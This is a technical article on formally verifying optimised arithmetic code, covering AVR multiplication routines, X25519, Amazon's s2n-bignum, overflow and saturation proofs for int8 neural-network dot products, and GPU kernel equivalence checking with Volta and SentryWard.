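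After a subtraction such as Aₗ − Aₕ, the carry flag is 1 exactly when Aₗ < Aₕ. One instruction then produces the mask by subtracting a register from itself with borrow, which leaves 0 if the flag is 0 and −1 (255 as an unsigned byte) if it is 1.

Since the solvers had trouble combining bit operations with integer arithmetic, Schoolderman added simple lemmas to connect the two, such as w ⊕ 255 = 255 − w for every byte w.

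### When the output overlaps the input

Several assertions that should have been obvious failed in the Karatsuba routines. They related register values to the original contents of memory. Schoolderman added more assertions to narrow down the failure.

The solver couldn't prove the assertions for the 48-bit routine because the precondition allowed the result to overlap an input in memory. The routine runs short of registers, so it stores the three lowest bytes of the result before it loads the upper halves of the inputs. If input A occupies addresses 100 to 105 and the result starts at address 103, the routine overwrites the upper half of A before reading it, and the product is wrong. Tests would be unlikely to find the problem because they would have to call the routine with overlapping addresses.

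In the 48-bit and 64-bit routines, moving the stores after the loads removed the problem. The 80-bit and 96-bit routines have too few free registers for that, so they need a precondition. If X is the address of an input and Z that of the output, it has the form

Z + m ≤ X or Z ≥ X + n

with m = 0 and n = 10 for 80 bits, and m = 6 and n = 12 for 96 bits. The same must hold for the other input.

Because of the difference in m, the 80-bit precondition allows Z = X, where the result overwrites the input from its first byte on, but the 96-bit precondition forbids it. A program that multiplies in place could therefore break when its programmer switches to the longer routine. Schoolderman didn't regard this as a bug in the original code, which came with no guarantee about overlaps, but users have to know about it.

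### How the cost grows

Schoolderman's results for all nine routines are below. Each annotation count includes the routine's postcondition, which was the only annotation the schoolbook routines needed.

| Routine | Lines | Annotations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook, 16-bit | 13 | 1 | under 1 s |
| Schoolbook, 24-bit | 33 | 1 | 1 s |
| Schoolbook, 32-bit | 59 | 1 | 4 s |
| Schoolbook, 40-bit | 93 | 1 | 10 s |
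| Schoolbook, 48-bit | 136 | 1 | 33 s |
| Karatsuba, 48-bit | 169 | 23 | 52 s |
| Karatsuba, 64-bit | 286 | 21 | 96 s |
| Karatsuba, 80-bit | 411 | 31 | 215 s |
| Karatsuba, 96-bit | 611 | 39 | 906 s |

If proof time grows as a power of code length, the exponent between two rows of the table is the logarithm of the ratio of the times divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the lengths. The exponent is about 2.5 between the 32-bit and 48-bit schoolbook routines, so doubling the length makes the proof take nearly six times as long. It averages 2.2 across the Karatsuba routines, but rises from 1.2 for the first increase in size to 3.6 for the last, where 49% more code takes more than four times as long to prove correct.

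Schoolderman attributes the growth to the increasing complexity of the verification conditions. Each instruction adds another version of the registers to the formula, and the solver may have to trace back through many earlier updates to determine a register's contents. Splitting the routine into blocks limits this only if the blocks stay short. The Karatsuba routines have seven blocks at every size, so their blocks get longer as the size increases.

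More annotations would have shortened the proof of the 96-bit routine. Schoolderman accepted 15 minutes of computer time instead of adding them, because writing annotations by hand was the main bottleneck.

### Two earlier approaches

Schmaltz and Schwabe (2015) had already verified the same 48-bit routines with far less human guidance, in *Verification of Optimised 48-bit Multiplications on AVR*. They modelled the chip in the proof assistant ACL2 and ran the code on symbols instead of numbers, which gave a formula for each of the 12 bytes of the result. They then used a SAT solver to compare each formula with the one from a simpler assembly program. A SAT solver handles only true-or-false variables, so they translated both formulas into such variables, one per bit.

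For the highest byte, the translation alone took about ten hours. For bytes 3 and 4 of the Karatsuba routine, Schmaltz and Schwabe stopped the solver after three days without an answer. They had already proved byte 5 correct, so they used the tools to prove that if byte 3 were wrong, byte 5 would be wrong too. This took less than an hour and implied that byte 3 was correct. The same method worked for byte 4.

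Schoolderman's proofs of the corresponding routines took 33 and 52 seconds. Most of the difference probably comes from keeping the formulas in integer arithmetic, where a carry is one term in a linear equation. In a formula about single bits, the solver has to reconstruct multiplication from bit operations. Schoolderman's specification is also easier to trust because it is the ordinary product, not a second assembly program.

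In 2014, Yu-Fang Chen and colleagues used another solver, Boolector, to verify part of an elliptic-curve calculation on 64-bit Intel-type processors. The hardest step, a 256-bit multiplication, took more than an hour to verify. Schoolderman points out that multiplying 256-bit numbers on a 64-bit machine takes about as many instructions as multiplying 32-bit numbers on the AVR, which Why3 verified in four seconds. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Chen and colleagues also verified the reduction of the result modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19.

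### From one routine to a library: X25519

X25519 is a widely used method for two parties to agree on a secret key over a public connection. Each party adds a point on an elliptic curve to itself a secret number of times, using arithmetic modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19. One number in this arithmetic fills 32 bytes, the size of the AVR's entire register file, so the code constantly moves data between registers and memory.

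In *Efficient Verification of Optimized Code*, Schoolderman and three colleagues verified the fastest AVR implementation. It has about 300 lines of C and, by the count in their slides, about 3,500 lines of assembly. The 256-bit multiplication calls a 128-bit routine, which contains three 64-bit multiplications, each built from 32-bit ones, so they could reuse parts of the earlier proof. This time they specified each block by its effect on the state just before it instead of by its role in Karatsuba's formula, which made some blocks easier for the provers.

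Pointers also caused difficulty, because many of the routines load a byte and advance the pointer in one instruction, and after many such steps the solvers could no longer determine which address a pointer held. The team added the address to each of these instructions as a ghost argument, with a precondition that the pointer equals that address. The provers check each precondition once and then use the plain address.

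The team's table of assembly routines totals 3,966 instructions, 485 annotations and 6,673 seconds of proof time, a little under two hours. The code is 6.5 times as long as the 96-bit routine, and the proof took 7.4 times as long. If proof time had kept growing as code length to the power of 2.2, the proof would have taken about 15 hours. The comparison is rough because the solver versions differ, but a likely reason the proof took less time is that the team proved nine routines separately, with an annotation for every 8 instructions instead of every 16. One routine of 138 instructions took 16 hours of human work. The slides for *Efficient Verification of Optimized Code* give about ten weeks for the whole project, labelled an "unreliable estimate".

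The proof revealed a bug in the original library. Its 256-bit multiplication and squaring routines stored temporary data below the stack pointer, in memory that the chip treats as free. If a timer or other device interrupted the calculation at the wrong moment, the interrupt handler could overwrite that data. The developers had tested the library well, but not with interrupts switched on.

The team found this bug while extending the model, not from a solver's report. The model had no instructions for direct access to the stack pointer, and to add them the team had to consider when such access is allowed. They replaced the faulty code and proved the new version correct. The proof also showed that two instructions were unnecessary and that part of the memory reserved for the result could hold temporary data, which saved 32 bytes of stack space.

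The proof still depends on Why3, the solvers, the C compiler and the assembler. The team trusted the solvers least, because they found during the project that version 2.0 of Alt-Ergo could accept a false statement as proved. They stopped using that version. They also had to stay with an old version of Why3 because newer ones produced formulas that the solvers handled inefficiently.

### s2n-bignum: verified assembly in production

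Amazon's s2n-bignum, part of its open-source cryptographic library AWS-LC, is a library of cryptographic arithmetic written in assembly for 64-bit ARM and x86 processors. Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, counted 615 routines with 1,013 proved properties. Rao, Lee and colleagues (March 2026), in *S2N-BIGNUM-BENCH*, extracted 2,284 theorems from s2n-bignum, of which 859 state that a routine computes the right result (437 for ARM and 422 for x86).

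All of the proofs use the proof assistant HOL Light, which accepts a theorem only if a core of about 400 lines of code has checked every step. A bug in the automation, like the one in Alt-Ergo, can therefore make a proof fail but can't make a false one pass. The proofs are also about the bytes of the machine code, which the build process compares with the object file, so the assembler doesn't have to be trusted. Harrison (2024) says in *The s2n-bignum library of formally verified ECC software* that working at this level takes much more effort, and that the proofs must deal with details such as exact positions on the stack.

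AWS Labs' *s2n-bignum* explains one specification in full, for a routine that multiplies two 256-bit numbers m and n modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19. The precondition is that the code and the two numbers are in memory and the output area doesn't overlap the code. The postcondition is that the processor reaches the return address with (m·n) mod (2²⁵⁵ − 19) in the output area. The frame condition lists the registers, flags and memory that the routine may change. Everything else must be unchanged, which Schoolderman specified with ghost registers. The output may overlap the inputs in this routine, but not in some others in the library.

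Amazon also tests its processor models, which Schoolderman could not do. According to the s2n-bignum soundness document, each automatic test runs random instructions in the model and on real hardware for 30 minutes, using eight processor cores, and compares the results. Some x86 instructions set flags differently on different chips. For these, the model allows every documented outcome, so a proof must hold for all of them.

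Guiding a proof assistant takes far more text than annotating code for a solver. Mazzucato and colleagues report 860,000 lines of proof, or about 1,400 per routine, although each proof file also lists the machine code it covers. Rao and colleagues say the largest proofs take several hours to check. They also gave the theorems to GPT-5.3-Codex, which proved 5.3% of them with one attempt each and no tools. That result, from early 2026, is a baseline for later models, not a measure of what AI can do now.

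One way to reduce the work is to split the proof in two. Mazzucato and colleagues describe first proving that a slower, simpler version of a routine is correct, and then proving that the optimised version gives the same results. When programmers rearrange the instructions for speed, only the second proof has to change.

The library has also moved beyond plain arithmetic. Amazon Web Services' *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes adding a routine that encrypts stored data, with inputs from 16 bytes to 16 megabytes. The proof, the largest in the library, uses loop invariants for long inputs and treats short ones case by case. Before the proof, the team simplified the original loop, which had several exits and a counter that moved both up and down. For typical inputs, the new code runs about as fast as the old or slightly faster. Any change to the routine now requires the proof to pass again.

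The specification for this routine describes the encryption standard step by step, because no short formula exists. The team ran the specification on test cases before using it. According to the soundness document, errors are harder to rule out in a specification like this than in a single line such as (m·n) mod p.

A correct result doesn't guarantee that a routine reads only the memory it should, or that its timing reveals nothing about secret data. Since late 2025 Amazon has proved both properties for nearly all the functions AWS-LC uses. The timing proofs show that neither the sequence of instructions a routine runs nor the memory addresses it accesses depend on secrets. The exception is one routine whose running time varies by design. The memory proofs still don't check for accesses below the stack pointer, which was the mistake in the AVR library. Amazon relies on careful programming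 and testing to prevent those.

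## Applying the method to an integer neural-network routine

The closest AI counterpart of the AVR routines is the 8-bit dot product, the sum of products that gives each entry in a matrix multiplication. Like those routines, it works on small integers, doesn't branch on data, and has overflow as its main hazard. Nobody appears to have published a deductive proof of such a routine, so the proof below is a worked example, not a reported result.

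### Quantisation

Training normally uses floating-point numbers. Quantisation replaces them with small integers to save memory and time. According to the *Quantization* documentation for PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, 8-bit integers take a quarter of the space of 32-bit floating-point numbers, and hardware typically computes with them two to four times as fast.

ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models*, from the documentation of a program that runs trained networks, gives the usual formula:

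real value ≈ scale · (stored integer − zero point)

The scale is a positive real number, and the zero point is the integer that represents 0. In the symmetric version, which the rest of this example uses, the zero point is 0.

Suppose a layer has the weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.63 with scale 0.01, and receives the inputs 2.0, 1.8 and 2.54 with scale 0.02. The stored weights are 50, −20 and 63, and the stored inputs are 100, 90 and 127. Their dot product is 5,000 − 1,800 + 8,001 = 11,201. Multiplying by both scales gives 2.2402, the dot product of the real numbers. If the next layer expects 8-bit inputs with scale 0.05, 2.2402 / 0.05 is about 44.8, so the code must turn 11,201 into 45.

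### The specification and the loop invariant

The plain version of the dot product is a short loop:

```
acc := 0
i := 0
while i < K:
    acc := acc + w[i]·x[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The arrays w and x hold K signed bytes each, with values from −128 to 127. The accumulator acc is a signed 32-bit integer, so it can hold values from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1.

Write S(i) for the sum of the first i products in ordinary, unlimited integers, so that S(0) = 0 and S(i+1) = S(i) + w[i]·x[i]. The postcondition is acc = S(K), and a suitable invariant is

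0 ≤ i ≤ K ∧ acc = S(i) ∧ −16,384·i ≤ acc ≤ 16,384·i

The bounds on acc already follow from acc = S(i), but proving this requires induction on i, which SMT solvers don't usually attempt. Including the bounds in the invariant lets the solver prove them one loop pass at a time.

The number 16,384 is the largest possible product, (−128)·(−128). The most negative product is −128·127 = −16,256. As in the AVR proof, the solver receives these bounds as a lemma. After the last pass, the accumulator holds at most 16,384·K, which must fit:

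16,384·K ≤ 2³¹ − 1

Since 16,384 is 2¹⁴, a dot product of 2¹⁷ = 131,072 terms reaches 2³¹ when every byte is −128. That is one more than the accumulator can hold, so the accumulator would wrap around to −2³¹. The precondition is therefore K ≤ 131,071, the largest bound that rules out overflow.

Current language models stay well below the limit. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, examined two models from the Qwen3 family, whose longest dot products have 12,288 terms. The largest sum that occurred was 2,374,517, about 1/900 of the limit.

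Because integer addition is exact, the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. A proof for the plain loop therefore carries over to code that splits the sum among many threads, once someone has proved that the threads together add every product exactly once.

A whole layer computes N such dot products, one for each output. It reads K bytes of input starting at address X and N·K bytes of weights starting at W, and writes N bytes of output starting at Y. All of this memory must be valid, and the output must not overlap the rest:

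Y + N ≤ X or X + K ≤ Y

Y + N ≤ W or W + N·K ≤ Y

The first condition guards against the overlap problem in the Karatsuba routines. Without the second, the layer could overwrite its own weights, which could make every later answer wrong until the program reloaded them.

### A proof that fails

Real code uses instructions that process many bytes at once. On many x86 processors, one of these is VPMADDUBSW, which multiplies unsigned bytes by signed bytes and adds the products in pairs. Each result has only 16 bits. If a sum doesn't fit, the instruction saturates, meaning that it returns the nearest value that does fit. For unsigned bytes u₀ and u₁ and signed bytes w₀ and w₁, its contract is

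r = max(−32,768, min(32,767, u₀·w₀ + u₁·w₁))

The same formula appears in Microsoft's *_mm_maddubs_epi16*, which documents the compiler function for a narrower form of the instruction, and in *PMADDUBSW*, a copy of the entry in Intel's processor manual.

Intel's *Nuances of int8 Computations* explains how the company's neural-network library, oneDNN, uses the instruction. Two more instructions add the 16-bit results to a 32-bit accumulator without further saturation. Since VPMADDUBSW needs one unsigned operand, the library adds 128 to every signed input, giving u[j] = x[j] + 128, which lies between 0 and 255. It then corrects the total:

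S(K) = (u[0]·w[0] + … + u[K−1]·w[K−1]) − 128·(w[0] + … + w[K−1])

The invariant now says that acc is the sum of the products u[j]·w[j] so far. To show that a pass preserves it, the solver must prove r = u₀·w₀ + u₁·w₁ for each pair. It can't, and it could return this counterexample:

u₀ = u₁ = 255, w₀ = w₁ = 127

The correct sum is 2·255·127 = 64,770, but the instruction returns 32,767. The counterexample reveals a real bug, since the program can reach this state on its first pass. The original inputs are both 127, so the dot product should be 2·127·127 = 32,258, but after the correction the code returns 32,767 − 128·254 = 255. Intel's documentation warns of this case.

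Restricting the weights to the range from −64 to 63 repairs the proof. The sum of a pair of products now lies between 2·255·(−64) = −32,640 and 2·255·63 = 32,130. Both bounds fit in 16 bits, so the instruction never saturates. No product exceeds 255·64 = 16,320 in magnitude, so the limit of 131,071 terms still holds. Restricting the inputs to the same range instead would not help, because the code adds 128 to them.

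This restriction is sufficient but stronger than necessary. The worst input has 255 wherever a weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative, or the reverse. So no input can cause saturation if and only if, in every pair, the positive weights add up to at most 128 and the negative ones to at least −128. For example, the pair (100, −100) is safe, but (100, 100) can saturate. This weaker condition accepts more networks, but it depends on which weights the code pairs up, so it must be checked again if the memory layout changes.

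Newer x86 processors have an instruction, VPDPBUSD, that adds four products directly to a 32-bit accumulator. A proof based on its contract needs no restriction on the weights. However, the shifted inputs allow products with magnitudes up to 255·128 = 32,640. If the proof requires every intermediate total to fit in 32 bits, the limit on K falls to 65,793.

### Checking the weights when they load

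The kernel claim is now that kernel(W, x) = W·x for all x and for all W with entries between −64 and 63. A program can check the condition on W by scanning the weights once when it loads them. If it finds a weight outside the range, it can reject the file or switch to a slower routine. After retraining, the program only has to repeat the scan. The scan needs its own proof, but the invariant is simply that every weight before position i is in the range.

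Existing software already supports this range, mostly as an option that the user must remember to set. *Add reduce_range to avoid overflow in int8 tensor* (Cui, 2026) added the option to PyTorch's quantisation library in April 2026. The reviewers considered choosing the range automatically for each processor but left the choice to the user, with the full range as the default.

An option can also fail to work as intended. In *Quantized Conv2d op bad output*, a PyTorch user reports that one way of quantising a network did not fully reduce the range, so sums still saturated. Scanning the stored weights would catch this, because the scan doesn't depend on how the weights were produced.

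ONNX Runtime comes closest to a checked precondition. Its *x86/64 U8S8 Gemm Precision Fix* describes an option, off by default, that checks for constant weights outside −64 to 63 on the affected processors and, if there are any, switches to a multiplication of unsigned bytes that doesn't saturate.

Without such a check, engineers have to look for symptoms. *Saturation (overflow) Issue Workaround*, in the documentation for OpenVINO, another Intel toolkit, recommends running the model on both an affected and an unaffected processor. It treats an accuracy difference of more than 1% as the main sign of saturation. This comparison can reveal only the saturation that the test inputs trigger.

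Other facts about the weights can serve as preconditions in the same way. The limit on K assumes that every weight could be −128. For known weights, a tighter bound is

|acc| ≤ 128·(|w[0]| + … + |w[K−1]|)

In the plain loop, a 32-bit accumulator therefore cannot overflow if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 16,777,215, however many weights there are. For a 16-bit accumulator, the limit is 255. *A2Q* (2023) builds such a limit into training, so the trained network can use a narrow accumulator without overflow.

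Most layers also add a constant, the bias b, to each dot product, and the proof needs room for it:

16,384·K + |b| ≤ 2³¹ − 1

The code stores the bias b as an integer whose scale is the product of the weight scale and the input scale. A very small scale makes this integer very large. With a scale of 10⁻¹⁰, for example, a bias of 1 becomes ten billion, which doesn't fit in 32 bits. ONNX Runtime's *Fix INT32 bias overflow in QOperator INT8 symmetric quantization* reports that this bug made some models lose more than 51% of their accuracy. A proof of the dot product alone could miss the bug, because if the conversion tool clamps the bias before storing it, the kernel can work as specified and still use the wrong bias. The conversion tool therefore needs its own check.

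### Rescaling to 8 bits

The next layer needs 8-bit inputs, so the code multiplies each sum by m, the product of the weight and input scales divided by the output scale. In the example, m = 0.01·0.02/0.05 = 0.004. oneDNN does this step in floating-point arithmetic. Integer-only code replaces m with a fraction M/2ᶜ, where M and c are whole numbers, because dividing by 2ᶜ takes only a bit shift. The specification is then

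q = ⌊(M·acc + 2ᶜ⁻¹) / 2ᶜ⌋

y = max(−128, min(127, q))

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Adding 2ᶜ⁻¹, which is half of 2ᶜ, turns this into rounding to the nearest integer. With c = 16, the best choice for M is 262. For the sum 11,201, the fraction is about 45.28, so y = 45 as required. Code that forgot to add the half would return 44, and the proof would fail.

The specification also has to define how ties are rounded. This formula rounds 2.5 up to 3, but a common floating-point rule rounds it to the even neighbour, 2. Code that follows the floating-point rule may be reasonable, but it doesn't meet this specification.

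The intermediate product M·acc needs its own overflow bound. If 0 ≤ M < 2³¹ and 1 ≤ c ≤ 62, the product is less than 2⁶² in absolute value, and the result still fits in a signed 64-bit integer after adding 2ᶜ⁻¹. In a signed 32-bit integer, the product would overflow even with M = 262 once acc passed about 8.2 million.

The final max and min saturate as well, but here saturation is part of the intended result. A sum of 40,000 would rescale to 160, which the code clamps to 127. A programmer who wants to relate y to the exact factor m can prove one more fact. Before clamping,

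|q − m·acc| ≤ 1/2 + |acc|·|m − M/2ᶜ|

For the sum 11,201, the second term is about 0.025, so replacing m with 262/65,536 can change the result only if m·acc lies within that distance of a tie. A larger c makes the term smaller.

Rescaling in floating-point arithmetic leaves more room for discrepancies. Chen gave two GPU kernels the same 8-bit inputs from 448 layers. Their integer sums had to agree, but some outputs differed by one step of the 16-bit output format because of how the kernels applied and rounded the scales. When Chen rounded the weight scales to powers of two, all the outputs matched exactly. Small differences like these can change what a full model generates. In the largest comparison, swapping the kernels changed all 64 generated texts.

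### The accuracy that quantisation costs

A proof of the dot product and the rescaling shows that the code computes the integer formulas, but it does not bound how far the quantised network departs from the original. A weight of 0.633 becomes 63, just as 0.63 does, and clamping discards anything beyond the 8-bit range. The repair that made the proof succeed was to store the same weights in 7 bits, which roughly doubles the gap between neighbouring values. OpenVINO's documentation warns that this may reduce accuracy.

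Engineers usually measure this loss on test data, but for small networks they can prove a bound on it. Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*, do so for fixed-point numbers, which are integers whose scale is a power of two. Their tool, Aster, takes a trained network, a range for each input and a maximum error. It then sets the number of bits for each operation so that nothing overflows and the output stays within the maximum error of the real-valued network's output for every input in the range.

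Aster first bounds the value of every operation, which determines how many bits the whole-number parts need. It then chooses the fractional bits by tracking errors from layer to layer. An error entering a layer grows by at most a factor A, the largest sum of absolute weights in any one of its neurons. With p fractional bits throughout, the dot product and the addition of the bias each contribute an error of at most 2⁻ᵖ. For two layers with exact inputs, the total is at most

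2·2⁻ᵖ·A + 2·2⁻ᵖ

If A = 0.35, five fractional bits keep the error below 0.085, while four allow an error of up to about 0.17. Aster turns such inequalities into an optimisation problem and searches for the solution that uses the fewest resources.

Lohar and colleagues tried Aster on 18 networks that control vehicles, aircraft and other machines. For 15 of them, Aster could guarantee an error of at most 0.001. The largest had 44,545 parameters. The other three failed because the bounds on their intermediate values grew to around a billion. One car controller with 500 hidden neurons took just under 50 seconds and needed between 18 and 34 bits for its numbers, compared with the 8 bits common in language models.

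In the aviation standard's terms, this bounds the difference between the trained model and the deployed software, |f₁ − f₂|, at least for the arithmetic. Aster must be run again after retraining. The proof also goes no further than the choice of number formats. A commercial compiler then turns the generated C code into a circuit, and nobody has proved that step correct.

Other work deals more directly with code but proves less about it, or nothing. *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (2020) applies a model checker, which explores a program's possible runs up to a limit, to C and GPU code, accounting for overflow and rounding. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a complete integer inference engine, but checks each part by comparing it with a floating-point version on a fixed test input. *Deciding Scale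 Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) proves when code for a 4-bit format can apply its scales at a different point without changing the result. The proofs are done by hand, backed by exhaustive checks, and don't cover the compiled machine code.

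## Checking an optimised GPU kernel against a reference

The overflow proof for the integer dot product holds on a GPU only if the threads that share the work add every product exactly once. The AVR routines didn't need this condition because they ran one instruction after another. A GPU runs thousands of threads at the same time, and they advance in an order the programmer doesn't control.

### Threads, shared memory and barriers

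A program starts a kernel by launching a grid of thread blocks. Every thread runs the same code and uses its block number and thread number to work out which data to process. A block typically has between 128 and 1,024 threads, which the hardware runs in groups of 32 called warps. Each thread has its own registers. The threads of a block share a small, fast memory of 48 to 256 kilobytes, and all blocks share the much larger global memory.

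In a typical kernel, each block copies some input from global to shared memory, computes one rectangular piece of the output, called a tile, and writes it back. Threads that exchange data through shared memory use barriers to make sure the data is ready before they read it. A thread that reaches a barrier waits until all threads of its block have arrived. Narrower barriers cover only some threads of one warp. Blocks usually can't wait for each other, so a program that needs the results of all blocks ends the kernel and launches a second one.

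Recent NVIDIA GPUs also have separate units that copy data and multiply matrices in the background. A thread starts such an operation and moves on before the operation finishes. This keeps the chip busy, but a thread can then have a data race with an operation it started itself.

### What a missing barrier does

The plain softmax kernel for four scores uses four threads. Each runs this code, where t is the thread's number, from 0 to 3, and buf is an array in shared memory:

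```
buf[t] := exp(x[t])
barrier
sum := buf[0] + buf[1] + buf[2] + buf[3]
y[t] := buf[t] / sum
```

If all four scores are 0, every exponential is 1 and every output should be 1/4. Without the barrier, thread 0 might read buf[3] before thread 3 has written it. If that cell still holds 0, thread 0 gets a sum of 3 and outputs 1/3.

Each thread writes to buf once and reads it five times, four times for the sum and once for the division. Without the barrier, the four threads' 24 accesses can happen in about 2.3 trillion orders. Each test run covers only one order, and repeated runs tend to produce similar ones. The threads belong to the same warp and usually advance together, so all the writes come first and the faulty kernel returns 1/4.

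Such a fault can appear in code that nobody has changed. In a widely cited NVIDIA tutorial on summing an array, the last three versions of the kernel leave out barriers between threads of the same warp, because older systems kept those threads in step. NVIDIA later withdrew that guarantee, so the three versions now have data races.

Earlier verifiers concentrated on such errors. GPUVerify (2012) and Faial (2021) prove only that a kernel has no data races. Driscoll and colleagues point out that most tools of this kind support only the barrier that covers a whole block. WEFT (2015) checks synchronisation in kernels where some warps produce data and others consume it.

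### Volta: one schedule stands for all

Volta takes a simple reference kernel as the specification and tries to prove that an optimised version produces the same outputs. It reads both kernels as PTX, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a compiler or an AI wrote them.

The user also supplies the number of threads and the sizes and locations of the arrays. Volta uses these to work out every branch, loop bound and memory address, and it rejects the kernel if any of them depends on the input data. Each thread's program is then a finite list of instructions without branches.

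Volta runs these lists on symbols instead of numbers, so after the first line of the softmax kernel, buf[0] holds the expression exp(x₀). It runs thread 0 until the thread reaches a barrier, then thread 1, and so on. Once all the threads have reached the barrier, Volta lets them continue. If all of them are waiting and no barrier can open, it reports a deadlock.

For each memory cell, Volta also records who read it, who last wrote to it, and which threads have synchronised with them since. It reports a race in two cases:

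- a thread reads a cell without having synchronised with its last writer;
- a thread writes to a cell without having synchronised with its last writer and all its readers.

In the softmax kernel without the barrier, thread 0 reads buf[1] and then thread 1 writes to it, so Volta reports a race.

Volta tries only one of the possible thread schedules and relies on a theorem to cover the rest. Driscoll and colleagues call this theorem confluence. If two runs of the same kernel diverge because their threads were scheduled differently, both can continue until they reach a common state. So if one schedule finishes without a race, every schedule finishes with the same outputs.

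The reason is that two steps by different threads can trade places without changing the result, unless both access the same cell and at least one writes to it. The race check catches exactly those conflicting pairs. When it finds none, repeatedly swapping neighbouring steps can turn any complete schedule into any other. The argument would fail if addresses or branches depended on data, because a different value could then change which cells a thread accesses. Driscoll and colleagues checked the theorem in the proof assistant Agda. They also proved that every race Volta reports can happen under some schedule.

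### Softmax with four inputs

For the plain kernel, Volta obtains this formula for the first output:

y₀ = exp(x₀) / S, where S = exp(x₀) + exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + exp(x₃)

The FlashAttention version, with its running maximum and running total, gives a more complicated one:

M₁ = max(x₀, x₁), M₂ = max(M₁, x₂), M₃ = max(M₂, x₃)

D = ((exp(x₀ − M₁) + exp(x₁ − M₁)) · exp(M₁ − M₂) + exp(x₂ − M₂)) · exp(M₂ − M₃) + exp(x₃ − M₃)

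y₀ = exp(x₀ − M₃) / D

To compare them, Volta multiplies out D and adds the exponents in each product. The first term becomes

exp(x₀ − M₁) · exp(M₁ − M₂) · exp(M₂ − M₃) = exp(x₀ − M₃)

The other terms simplify in the same way, so D = exp(−M₃) · S, and the common factor cancels to leave exp(x₀) / S. The proof does not depend on which score is the largest.

For example, if the scores are 0, ln 2, ln 4 and 0, their exponentials are 1, 2, 4 and 1. The plain kernel divides each by their sum, 8, and returns 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. In the FlashAttention version, the running total goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 2, and the maximum ends at ln 4. The first output is therefore (1/4) / 2 = 1/8, matching the plain kernel.

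For a whole class of kernels, the difference between two outputs can be written, apart from a denominator, as

p₁ · exp(h₁) + … + pₘ · exp(hₘ)

where the p's and h's are polynomials in the inputs, and the h's are all different and have no constant term. Driscoll and colleagues prove that such a sum is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero. Volta can therefore collect the terms with the same exponent and check whether their coefficients cancel.

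With a single input variable, the proof divides the sum by its fastest-growing exponential. As the variable increases, all the other terms shrink towards zero, so the polynomial that remains must too. This is possible only if that polynomial is zero everywhere. Removing that term and repeating the argument shows that the other polynomials are also zero.

The theorem doesn't cover maxima or nested exponentials, as in a softmax of a softmax. Volta has simplification rules for both, but they may fail on some correct kernels. Volta doesn't support square roots, which most normalisation layers use.

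General-purpose solvers have trouble with these formulas. Z3 stopped without an answer after three seconds when given one output of each of the three FlashAttention kernels. When Driscoll and colleagues added the rule exp(x) · exp(y) = exp(x + y), it ran for more than five minutes and still stopped without an answer. Volta took about six seconds on the first output. It reuses earlier simplifications, so a typical later output took about 0.09 seconds.

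### How long the proofs take

The times below are for the version of Volta published in October 2026. Each covers one thread block.

| Optimised kernel | Building the formulas | Comparing them |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 128 numbers, three versions | under 0.01 s | under 0.01 s |
| Matrix multiplication, six hand-written versions | 30–39 s | 90–94 s |
| Attention, three FlashAttention versions | 4–8 s | about 154 s |
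| Matrix multiplication, three versions by Claude Code | 28–40 s | 13 s |
| AI-written convolution | 32 s | 14 s |

Stanford researchers had a language model optimise the convolution over 13 rounds, and the result ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's own. While verifying it, Driscoll and colleagues found code where 64 threads read from a 48-element array. The GPUs they tried returned zeros for the extra reads, and the code ignored them, so no test failed. NVIDIA's memory checker, Compute Sanitizer, can miss such reads too. Volta reports them as errors because future hardware may not tolerate them.

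Driscoll and colleagues found that checking time grows quickly with tile size for matrix multiplications generated by the TileLang compiler. The first column of times comes from their 2025 prototype, which they have since rewritten in Rust and run on a different machine.

| Tile | Comparing, 2025 | Comparing, 2026 | Building, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 × 32 | 11 s | 2.5 s | 1.1 s |
| 64 × 32 × 32 | 63 s | 10.9 s | 4.5 s |
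| 64 × 64 × 32 | 440 s | 60.4 s | 18.6 s |

Doubling two of the three dimensions made the comparison take 40 times as long in the prototype and 24 times as long in the new version. The dimensions can't keep doubling for long, because a block's tile has to fit within the hardware resources available to each block.

Volta's other restrictions matter more for current kernels. It compares only the first block of each kernel, on the assumption that the others behave the same way, so it can't check an optimisation that moves work from one block to another. It also doesn't support background copies, which the fastest recent kernels depend on.

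### Barriers that count data

*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) verifies kernels that use these background operations. In its main example, a matrix multiplication, a producer warp starts copies of the next two input tiles into shared memory. A consumer warp must wait until both copies have arrived before it instructs the matrix unit to multiply the tiles.

The two warps coordinate through a newer type of barrier with two counters, one for the threads that have yet to arrive and one for the amount of data still on its way. When both reach zero, the current phase ends, the waiting threads continue, and the counters reset for the next phase.

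In older barriers the counter could only go down, but the data counter also goes up whenever a thread announces another copy. Suppose the code copies two tiles of 8,192 numbers each. In the correct version, a thread announces all 16,384 numbers at once. In a faulty version, it announces each copy separately, so the outcome depends on how fast the first copy is. Each pair of counters lists the thread counter first and the data counter second.

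| Slow first copy | Counters | Fast first copy | Counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread arrives, announces copy 1 | 0; 8,192 | Thread arrives, announces copy 1 | 0; 8,192 |
| Thread announces copy 2 | 0; 16,384 | Copy 1 finishes, phase ends | 0; 0 |
| Copy 1 finishes | 0; 8,192 | Multiplication starts too early | 1; 0 |
| Copy 2 finishes, phase ends | 0; 0 | Thread announces copy 2 | 1; 8,192 |

If the first copy finishes before the next instruction does, the matrix unit multiplies by a tile that hasn't arrived. A copy normally takes longer than that, so tests would probably almost never reveal the error.

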